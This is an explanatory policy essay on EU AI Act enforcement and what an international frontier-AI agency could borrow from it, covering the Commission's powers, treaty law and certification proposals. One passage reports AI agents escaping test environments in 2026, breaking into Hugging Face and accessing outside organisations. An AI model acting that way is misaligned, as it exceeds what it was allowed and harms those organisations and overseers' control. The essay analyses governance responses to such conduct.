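# What an international AI agency can and cannot borrow from the governance of the EU AI Act

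## The EU's AI regulators and the proposed international agency

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, adopted it in 2024, and its provisions have taken effect in stages since then. The Act covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a product with a purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the duties on its maker grow with the harm it could do. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

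In September 2026, leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission asked the members of the United Nations to explore an international institution for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. They left its design open. States would create such an international AI agency by agreement, and it would set standards for advanced AI, verify compliance, or both. The EU already has regulators that can inspect these models and fine the companies that make them, so its system is an obvious one to borrow from, though it is much less clear how much of it would work outside the EU.

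### Who does what under the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and, in some fields, such as competition, also enforces them directly against companies. It has one member from each EU country, but members may not take instructions from any government. The AI Office is part of the Commission, although its name suggests a separate agency. The Act's definition, which Marcelin quotes, makes it a "function" of the Commission. The Office's officials handle daily supervision, and the Commission makes the decisions that bind companies.

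*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) sets out three options for the EU: keep the work inside the Commission, give it to an EU agency at arm's length, or split it between the two. It favours the split as a way to balance the strengths and weaknesses of the other two. For general-purpose models, the EU kept enforcement inside the Commission, so the AI Office has no independence, budget or legal standing apart from the Commission's. Anyone who wants to copy the AI Office therefore has to ask how much of the Commission they would also need to copy.

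National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Each of the 27 member states had to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025. The notifying authority designates the organisations that check high-risk systems before sale. The market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can demand documents and impose fines. Marcelin notes that the Commission's list of national contact points still had only eight of 27 entries in March 2026.

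The states also meet in the AI Board. Under Article 65, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, each state sends one representative for a three-year term, renewable once, and one of them chairs the Board. The AI Office attends without a vote and serves as the Board's secretariat, convening meetings at the chair's request and preparing the agenda. The Board advises the Commission and coordinates the national authorities, but it cannot give the AI Office orders.

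On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission had chosen for two-year terms. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, how to evaluate them and which ones belong in the most dangerous class. The Commission appointed an advisory forum the same day. Companies, start-ups, universities and civil society groups are members, and the standardisation bodies and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent seats. The forum has a broad remit, and its advice is not binding.

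National authorities make most enforcement decisions about AI systems, with support from EU bodies, but the Commission decides on general-purpose models, with advice from states and scientists. Article 88, in activeMind.legal's edition, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the chapter on these models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority concerned about a model can ask the Commission to act but cannot itself open a case against the model's maker under that chapter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees this centralization as an advantage over EU data protection law, which national regulators, some of them short of staff, have enforced slowly and unevenly.

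EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, bans systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and reduces paperwork for smaller companies. It did not change the Commission's powers over models. In its original proposal of November 2025, the Commission had also asked to extend the AI Office's supervision to AI systems where one company makes both the system and the model inside it. Marcelin describes that proposal as a further centralisation.

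### One model and the Commission's powers

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act. They would therefore apply to a California company that releases a new general-purpose model and sells access to it in Europe.

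The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do damage across the whole EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Novelli and colleagues warned in 2024 that the threshold was quickly going out of date because smaller models kept getting more capable. They expected companies with models below the threshold to fight their classification up to the EU's Court of Justice.

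*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official European Commission explainer, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A company that has built its own product on a provider's model may complain to the Commission, which published a complaints channel for such companies in July 2026. The scientific panel may also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts, but the alert does not oblige the Commission to act.

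The formal sequence starts with a request for information under Article 91, in which the Commission may demand the documentation the provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send such a request when it needs the information for its own work, but it cannot itself compel a company to answer.

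If officials cannot settle the question from the documents, they can examine the model itself, which is the most intrusive power in the Act for a company whose whole value lies in its model. Article 92 allows this when the company's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or when the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The AI Office must consult the AI Board first. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it may request access through an API (the interface through which other programs use a model) or by further technical means, including access to the source code.

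Depending on the findings, the Commission may request under Article 93 that the provider take steps to comply with its obligations, or that it restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level, the Commission may also request measures to reduce the risk. To avoid such requests, the provider can offer commitments during a dialogue with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make them binding and close the matter. Christoph points out that EU competition law has nearly the same procedure, in which a company agrees to change its conduct and avoids a finding that it broke the law.

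Article 93 lets the Commission request measures from a provider but gives it no means of switching a model off. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on models, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access to the model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than 9 billion euros. Christoph also gives a lower maximum, 1% or 7.5 million euros, for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four offences. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer. The company can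 then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The member states do not vote on the case at any stage. The AI Office consults the Board before an evaluation, informs the Board when acting on an alert, and tells it about fines "as appropriate". States have more control over the general rules of procedure. The Commission must set out in separate legal acts how evaluations and fining proceedings will run, and a committee of national officials votes on those drafts and can block them. Unusually, governments have agreed to have almost no say in what the Commission does to a particular company.

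### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. Christoph cites a report in which Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise models by 2030.

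The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI, describes a change of tone after a year of very cooperative supervision. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish trade blog TIC's en la Web, the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than thirty providers had received requests, some about the safety of the most advanced models and others about copyright and transparency.

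During the summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) got out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had done something similar to three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that officials had not previously spoken publicly of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

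In mid-October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies were in preparation. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they could open before the end of the month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December. The Commission has yet to fine a provider of a general-purpose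 model.

It may also lose the argument about whether the Act applies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October. The duties depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, and the agents escaped during tests, when a company may not yet be selling the model. However, the Commission's explainer on its powers includes a duty to notify the Commission as soon as a provider knows that it is *developing* one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if nothing before the sale counted. The first cases, if they open, will probably depend on this point. It also matters outside Europe, because an international agency would presumably want to know about dangerous models before anybody sells them, and the EU's power over foreign companies comes from their wish to sell there.

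### Two distinctions

The Commission can threaten a Californian company with a fine without first asking 27 governments, because the EU acts as a supranational organisation under the AI Act. Political scientists call an organisation supranational if its decisions can bind its members, and people and companies inside them, without each member's consent to each decision. If the Commission fines a provider in Paris, for example, an objection from the French government does not stop the fine. In an intergovernmental organisation, member states keep the power to decide, and each has only the obligations it has accepted. NATO members, for example, decide by consensus, so one firm objection is enough to prevent a decision.

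States can give up control by delegation or by pooling, and the difference will matter for any agency that includes rivals. In delegation, states leave a decision to a body that is not made up of states, such as a court or a secretariat (an international organisation's permanent staff and its head). EU member states have delegated enforcement of the AI Act against model providers to the Commission. In pooling, states still decide together, but by majority vote, so none of them has a veto. The Council does this when it passes EU laws by qualified majority (a weighted majority), as it did with the AI Act.

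A government that delegates authority may have officials decide against it, while one that pools authority may have other governments do so. The EU's members came to accept both over decades in which they were already allies or at least close trading partners. An agreement on AI could in principle include one without the other. For example, its members might trust a technical staff to run tests but insist on unanimity for every decision about how to respond to the results.

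### The calls for an international institution

Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 national statements at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the appeal that comes closest to proposing an agency. The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to start from existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that would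 set standards, "enable verification" and convene states once models pass certain levels of capability.

The signatories cautiously ask states to explore an institution that would "enable" verification, which could mean that it inspects for itself or only that it helps others to inspect. The AI Act provides for having a model withdrawn (Article 93) and for fines (Article 101), but the text proposes neither power. The power to convene states has no real counterpart in the EU's case procedure, where officials raise a dangerous model with the company and not with its government. The leaders also want testing before release, a stage at which lawyers doubt the reach of the EU's own rules.

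At publication, the appeal had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed as head of the body that enforces the AI Act. The countries included Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, home to most of the companies that build frontier models, had not signed. Neither had Britain, France or Russia, so no permanent member of the UN Security Council was represented. The appeal remains open to other leaders, but for now most of the states backing the institution are not ones it would have to inspect.

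Singapore went a little further a few days later, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves the details to later agreements, as the UN's convention on climate change does. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan also saw a possible need for a standard-setting institution. He gave two existing examples, the International Telecommunication Union, which sets common technical standards for communications networks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Telecommunications standards need little enforcement, since equipment that does not meet them will not connect,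 whereas nuclear agreements need inspectors because a state might want to cheat. Balakrishnan thought it too late to halt development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, and he wanted all states, including those without advanced models, to have a meaningful part in whatever comes next. President Erdoğan of Türkiye also called for a common international legal framework.

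In November the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed to countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing the risks of AI within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). A year may be enough for a declaration or a negotiating mandate, but it is very short for a treaty, and an institution with powers like the Commission's would take far longer.

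The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, had stated their positions by then. On 23 September France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened ministers for the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the Center on International Cooperation, China's ambassador answered from the opposite position. That fits with earlier Chinese policy, since Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. But an agency with powers of verification would ask China to let inspectors into its laboratories, and a government can support an international organisation and still refuse that.

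Kratsios rejected global governance, and a supranational body on the EU's pattern would be global governance. The United States has nevertheless made what the Center calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so it does not refuse every arrangement with a rival. Great powers have also accepted a form of supranational authority in the UN Security Council. Its resolutions can bind every UN member, including the many that have no seat on it, which is about as supranational as the UN gets. The five permanent members agreed to this with a veto, a protection the EU's members lack when the Commission decides a case against a company.

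A treaty could borrow the wording of Articles 90 to 92 of the EU AI Act almost unchanged, including the provisions for expert alerts, reasoned requests for information and access to models for outside evaluators. In Europe, though, those provisions work because of the EU's legal and political institutions. The Act is directly applicable in every member state, with no national statute needed. The Court of Justice has compulsory jurisdiction, so it can hear a case against a party that has not agreed to that case. A common budget pays the officials, and governments that lose a vote in the Council are still bound by the law. A global agency would start with none of these and would have to find substitutes or do without. It would also need governments that distrust one another to leave decisions to an independent secretariat and limit themselves to giving advice.

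## Law that binds companies without national legislation

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 without needing a vote in any national parliament. The EU adopted the Act as a regulation, and Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes every regulation "directly applicable in all Member States". A directive would have set a result and left each state to pass its own law to achieve it, so companies would have faced 27 statutes, some of them probably late. An international AI agency would be in a weaker position than the EU is with a directive, because it would have no Commission to take members to court if they ignored the treaty's deadlines.

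### Direct applicability, direct effect and primacy

A directly applicable EU rule becomes part of national law without a national statute. A rule has direct effect if a person or company can rely on it before a national court. Under primacy, a judge must apply the EU rule when it conflicts with a national one. Article 288 mentions only direct applicability. The Court of Justice developed direct effect and primacy in the 1960s, in disputes over a customs charge and an electricity bill.

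Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it 8% duty where the rate had been 3%. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, forbade members to raise duties on each other's goods. But the ban was addressed to states, and three of the six member governments argued that a company could not invoke it. In 1963 the Court ruled for the company. It held that the treaty had created a new legal order whose subjects included private persons as well as states, and that the ban was clear and unconditional enough for a judge to apply without further legislation.

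Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, owned shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised. He refused to pay a bill of less than 2,000 lire and argued that the nationalisation broke the Community treaty. The Italian government answered that an Italian judge had to apply Italian law, and that the nationalisation statute was more recent than the treaty. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964) the Court held that a member state could not use a later statute to override law it had accepted together with the other member states.

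For AI models, direct applicability is the most important of these doctrines, because the Commission enforces the rules and seldom needs a private claimant to invoke them. Primacy means that national laws cannot override the rules. If the French parliament passed a law exempting Mistral, a French model developer, French courts would have to set that law aside. Direct effect matters more to someone who wants to rely on the Act in a lawsuit, which is possible only where a provision is precise enough for a court to apply.

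A directly applicable regulation can still leave work to national governments, as the AI Act does for most AI systems, and they can be slow to do it. The EU avoided this problem for general-purpose models by writing the duties into a regulation and having the Commission enforce them. An international agency that copied only the duties would gain much less, because it would still depend on governments for enforcement.

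### Two routes to the same laboratory

If a treaty copied one of the AI Act's duties word for word, such as the duty to evaluate the most capable models and report serious incidents, it would affect a laboratory quite differently from the Act.

| Stage | AI Act | Treaty with the same duty | Where the treaty can break down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Parliament and Council adopt a regulation, which also binds governments that voted against it | Governments negotiate a text and sign it | A state with large AI companies does not sign |
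| Consent | No further step | Each state ratifies, usually after a vote in its parliament | Signatories do not ratify, or too few do for the treaty to enter into force |
| National law | No further step for general-purpose models | Each parliament passes a statute that puts the duty on companies | A state passes no statute, or one with gaps |
| Supervision | The Commission requests information and evaluates models | A national regulator does the same | The regulator lacks staff, powers or its government's support |
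| Penalty | The Commission fines the company | A national regulator or court applies the national penalty | The penalty is too low, or nobody imposes it |

A state that signs a treaty must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. In 1996, the United States signed the treaty banning nuclear test explosions, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. An American president needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, so an AI treaty would need support from both parties.

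The EU still depends on its members to collect unpaid fines, because it has no bailiffs. If a company refuses to pay, Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires national authorities to enforce the Commission's decision without reopening the case. They may check only that the document is authentic. A treaty could copy this provision too, but it would work only in countries whose own law required officials to obey it.

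### Whether a treaty can bind a company

States can write a treaty that creates law for companies, though they rarely want to. The EU itself rests on treaties. Its earliest forerunner, the European Coal and Steel Community, began with a 1951 treaty that let an international authority issue binding decisions to coal and steel companies and fine them. The Andean Community in South America later adopted much of the EU's approach. Lawyers often say that treaties bind only states, which is true of most treaties but too strong as a rule. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the same claim when it contrasts EU regulations, which automatically bind companies, with every other instrument of international law.

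Countries also differ in how treaties take effect in domestic law. In the Netherlands, a treaty provision that is clear enough to bind everyone takes effect once the government has published it, and prevails over Dutch statutes. In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. The American position, which matters most for AI, is in between. The US Constitution lists treaties among the "supreme Law of the Land", but American courts enforce a treaty directly only if they consider it "self-executing", meaning intended to operate as domestic law without an act of Congress.

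*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows how much can depend on that. A Texas court had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had never told him that he could have the Mexican consulate informed of his arrest, a right he had under a treaty the United States had ratified. Mexico sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In 2004 that court ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín's. President George W. Bush then instructed state courts to comply.

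The US Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that Texas did not have to comply with the international court's judgment. The justices accepted that the United States had an obligation under international law. But the majority read the UN Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's judgments, as a promise of future action by governments, which American judges could not enforce without legislation. It also held that the president could not turn such a promise into domestic law alone, because that is a job for Congress. Congress did not act, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

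An order from an international AI agency to a Californian company would run into the same problem. The White House might be able to use other powers, such as those in export control statutes, but it could not make the order enforceable just by announcing that the country would comply. Congress can also override a treaty within the United States by passing a later statute that conflicts with it. The Italian government claimed the same right in *Costa*.

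Congress could solve much of this in advance, as it did for commercial arbitration. In 1970 it passed a statute to carry out a treaty on arbitration, and American courts now regularly enforce awards that arbitrators abroad have made against companies, without needing a new law for each award. A similar statute could give effect to an AI agency's future decisions, although letting an international body withdraw a product is a much larger concession than letting private arbitrators settle a debt.

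### How national law carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a good test of the treaty route because it has to reach private industry, where ordinary factories make and use chemicals that could also go into weapons. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London non-profit that helps governments write laws that implement treaties, describes two duties the convention places on states. Article VI requires each state to ensure that anyone under its jurisdiction uses toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, which means regulating companies. Article VII requires each state to adopt the national measures needed to do this, criminal law in particular.

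Britain passed its statute, the Chemical Weapons Act, in 1996. Companies, universities and public bodies send information to the British government, which compiles it into declarations for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the declaration of past activity is due within 90 days of the end of the year. Planned activity with the most tightly controlled chemicals must be declared at least 90 days before the year begins. China, a great power that guards its sovereignty closely, has also built an administration to carry out the treaty's duties on companies. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it has national regulations, a permanent office in the industry ministry and further bodies in the provinces.

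Coverage is still patchy. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 130 of the 193 member states had legislation covering all the basic measures by the end of July 2025. Another 36 had covered some of them, and 27 had no legislation or had not reported any. These measures are the minimum for a country with no chemical plants to declare. They include definitions, controls on chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, their extension to offences abroad, a legal basis for detailed regulations, and a national authority. Progress has also slowed. OPCW (2021) counted 118 states with the full set, and OPCW (2024) counted 128.

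These figures come from the governments themselves. When the OPCW's staff asked for updates in 2025, only nine of the 27 states without reported legislation replied. Of the 193 members, 192 have named a national authority, which suggests that governments find it much easier to designate an office than to pass a law for it to enforce. The staff have also had to advise governments on updating their statutes after the members amended the treaty's lists of chemicals. AI standards would need to change far more often, so national AI laws would have to refer to the agency's current standards instead of copying them.

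For AI, though, the number of states without an implementing statute matters less than which states they are. A country with no chemical industry can leave a gap in its law for years without much danger, and most countries have no frontier AI laboratory. A missing statute in the United States or China would do more harm than sixty missing elsewhere. A national statute can also weaken the treaty duty it implements. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception that the treaty does not contain.

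Even the Security Council's binding decisions need national law. A bank that freezes an account under Council sanctions does so because its own country's law requires it to. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that each state has to implement the sanctions itself and report back on how it has done so.

### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

States can already sign a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, and one ratification. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026,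 after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The treaty is therefore still not in force two years after the ceremony, while the Commission already enforces the AI Act. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty takes effect about three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

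If the Council of Europe treaty enters into force, it will still leave governments considerable choice in how they cover companies. It applies its principles fully to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private actors, Article 3 requires each party to "address risks and impacts" and to declare how it will do so. A party can apply the treaty's main chapters to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the chapters, while Ukraine has chosen other measures, which its declaration does not specify.

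The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. (CAIDP is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group.) The negotiators included the United States, Canada, Japan and European governments. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. A treaty that both the United States and the EU could sign was unlikely to impose the AI Act's duties on companies.

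In its declaration on the treaty, the EU undertakes to apply the main chapters to companies through the AI Act. The draft decision on concluding it, reproduced by EU Monitor, goes further and has the EU implement the treaty "exclusively" through the Act and other existing EU law. A company in Paris therefore gets its duties from the Act, an EU regulation, and would have them even without the treaty.

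### Mining companies and the seabed

The International Seabed Authority is a partial exception to the pattern, since it deals with companies directly. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives it control over the minerals of the deep seabed beyond any country's waters. A company that wants to explore there signs a contract with the Authority, often for fifteen years. The contract obliges the company to follow the Authority's rules and report on its work. If the company seriously breaks the rules, the Authority can impose a financial penalty or suspend or end the contract.

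Companies sign contracts with the Authority because it controls access to something they want, and it has no power over a company that never applies. The arrangement still relies on states, because a mining company needs a member state to sponsor it, and the sponsor must have laws and procedures that keep the company to its contract.

The United States has not joined the convention and has its own statute for licensing seabed mining. In April 2025 the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied under that statute for a permit to mine an area of the Pacific where the group's other subsidiaries already had exploration contracts with the Authority. The Authority's secretary-general objected. If a company can get what it wants from a powerful state outside the system, its contract with the Authority does little to constrain it.

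An AI agency could use contracts only if it had something to offer companies. AI companies already have their models and data, and most buy their chips from other companies. States could give the agency control over a large shared computing centre, or over the supply of advanced chips, and make access conditional on accepting its rules. But states would first have to agree to give up that control, which is harder than agreeing on the text of a contract.

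### Legal reach and market power

The EU has a hold on foreign companies because giving up a market of about 450 million people is expensive. Any country could write a law with the AI Act's legal reach over foreign companies that sell in its market. But if Luxembourg did so on its own, an American company that disliked the law could stop selling there and hardly notice the loss.

Golpayegani and colleagues mention the "Brussels effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. A company that has to meet EU rules for its European customers may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of its product. No foreign government has to agree to this, but it depends on the company's own calculation, and companies sometimes decide against it. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next Llama models, which could process images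 as well as text, out of the EU because of what it called unpredictable regulation.

Market power also works poorly against dangers that arise before a sale, such as the escape of AI agents during tests in the summer of 2026. A laboratory that uses its most capable model only for its own research would lose little from a ban on selling it.

An international agency would have no market of its own to close. It could get legal reach from its members' statutes, but it would also need its members to jointly threaten to close their markets or withhold their exports.

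### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agency designed around this problem. Its International AI Organization would certify countries and leave national regulators to supervise companies. States would first agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Each would write these into its own law and set up a regulator, and the organisation would check whether the country's system met the standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

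The proposal thus keeps national legislation but gives governments a reason to pass it. It also discourages members from leaving the trade bans to others, since a country could lose its own certificate if its law did not enforce the bans. Trager and colleagues expect this rule to make enforcement stronger because states would have to act together to avoid punishing a rule-breaker, whereas they ordinarily have to act together to punish one.

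Some proposals for an international AI agency take their models from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body in Paris, assesses how well governments control money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. It cannot fine a bank or change a country's law, but banks elsewhere treat business with the listed countries as riskier, and governments often change their laws to get off the list. This is fairly good evidence that outside assessment can lead countries to pass laws where a treaty obligation might not.

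The design would also benefit states with AI laboratories. Their own regulators would deal with the companies, so fewer foreigners would have access to model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and trade secrets. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The standards could go further than the AI Act by covering training and internal use, because the certificate would depend on a country's oversight and not on the sale of any particular model. Certification would not cover AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes.

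*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies more heavily on chips. It proposes an agency that would monitor companies and data centres as well as national rules, and a separate agreement under which only countries that complied could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. A handful of governments could run the system, because many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, and the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would not protect a country for long, because new generations of chips appear quickly. Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous computing power, and accepts that his case would be much weaker if they did not.

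Either version would place heavy demands on the largest AI powers. The United States would need a federal statute with binding duties for frontier developers, and a regulator strong enough to pass an international assessment. It would have to let foreigners judge that regulator's work, despite its stated opposition to global governance of AI, and sell advanced chips to China if China earned a certificate, or at least explain its refusal. China would have to show outsiders that its regulators could control its own AI companies, including those that work closely with the state. Both countries would have to cut off trade with friendly countries that failed the assessment.

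Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that also includes China, because of general hostility between the two sides, Chinese anger over chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such a group could put real pressure on China by withholding chips, but this would also encourage smuggling, Chinese chip production and ways to train good models with less computing power. He also expects resentment from large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which could lose access to chips if their own regulation fell short. The Emirates signed the September appeal for an international institution, so that risk may be an early test of how far the signatories would go to support one.

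The threat hardly works without the United States. If the twenty countries behind the appeal founded the organisation and the United States refused to join, Germany, Canada and Kenya would have to ban ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, along with imported goods that companies had designed or produced with their help. This would damage their own economies far more than the American one. The Netherlands could in theory refuse to export the machines that print advanced chips. But Belfield attributes supplier states' cooperation with today's export controls partly to their alliance with the United States, and that alliance gives them no reason to use the same controls against it.

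Membership would not remove the difficulty entirely. The Financial Action Task Force has put South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates on its public list of countries under increased monitoring, but never the United States, although in 2016 its assessors found that American rules on disclosing the real owners of companies did not comply with its standards. The overall American record was better than that of many listed countries, so its absence from the list does not prove favouritism. Still, the rule that makes Trager and colleagues' trade bans hard to avoid works only if members struggle to agree on leniency. If the United States or China failed an assessment, nearly all members would want leniency, and the organisation's board could grant the certificate anyway.

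## A court that states cannot refuse

If France let its companies break the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the Commission could take France to the Court of Justice of the European Union, even if every other member state agreed to ignore the breach. France could not refuse the Court's jurisdiction, because every state accepts it when it joins the EU.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which sits in Luxembourg, consists of two courts. The General Court hears most of the cases that companies bring against the Commission. The higher court, called simply the Court of Justice, hears appeals and cases against member states. For the AI Act, the two courts review the Commission's decisions, tell national judges what EU law means, and rule against governments that break it.

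### Companies against the Commission

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives a company two months to ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it. The company can argue that the Commission lacked the power to make the decision, broke an important procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. Judges generally give the Commission some leeway on complex technical questions, probably including whether a model poses systemic risk.

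The EU courts review fines more thoroughly than the Commission's other decisions, because they can also change the amount. When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 of the AI Act requires it to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and what commitments the provider had made. The provider can argue that the Commission got any of these wrong.

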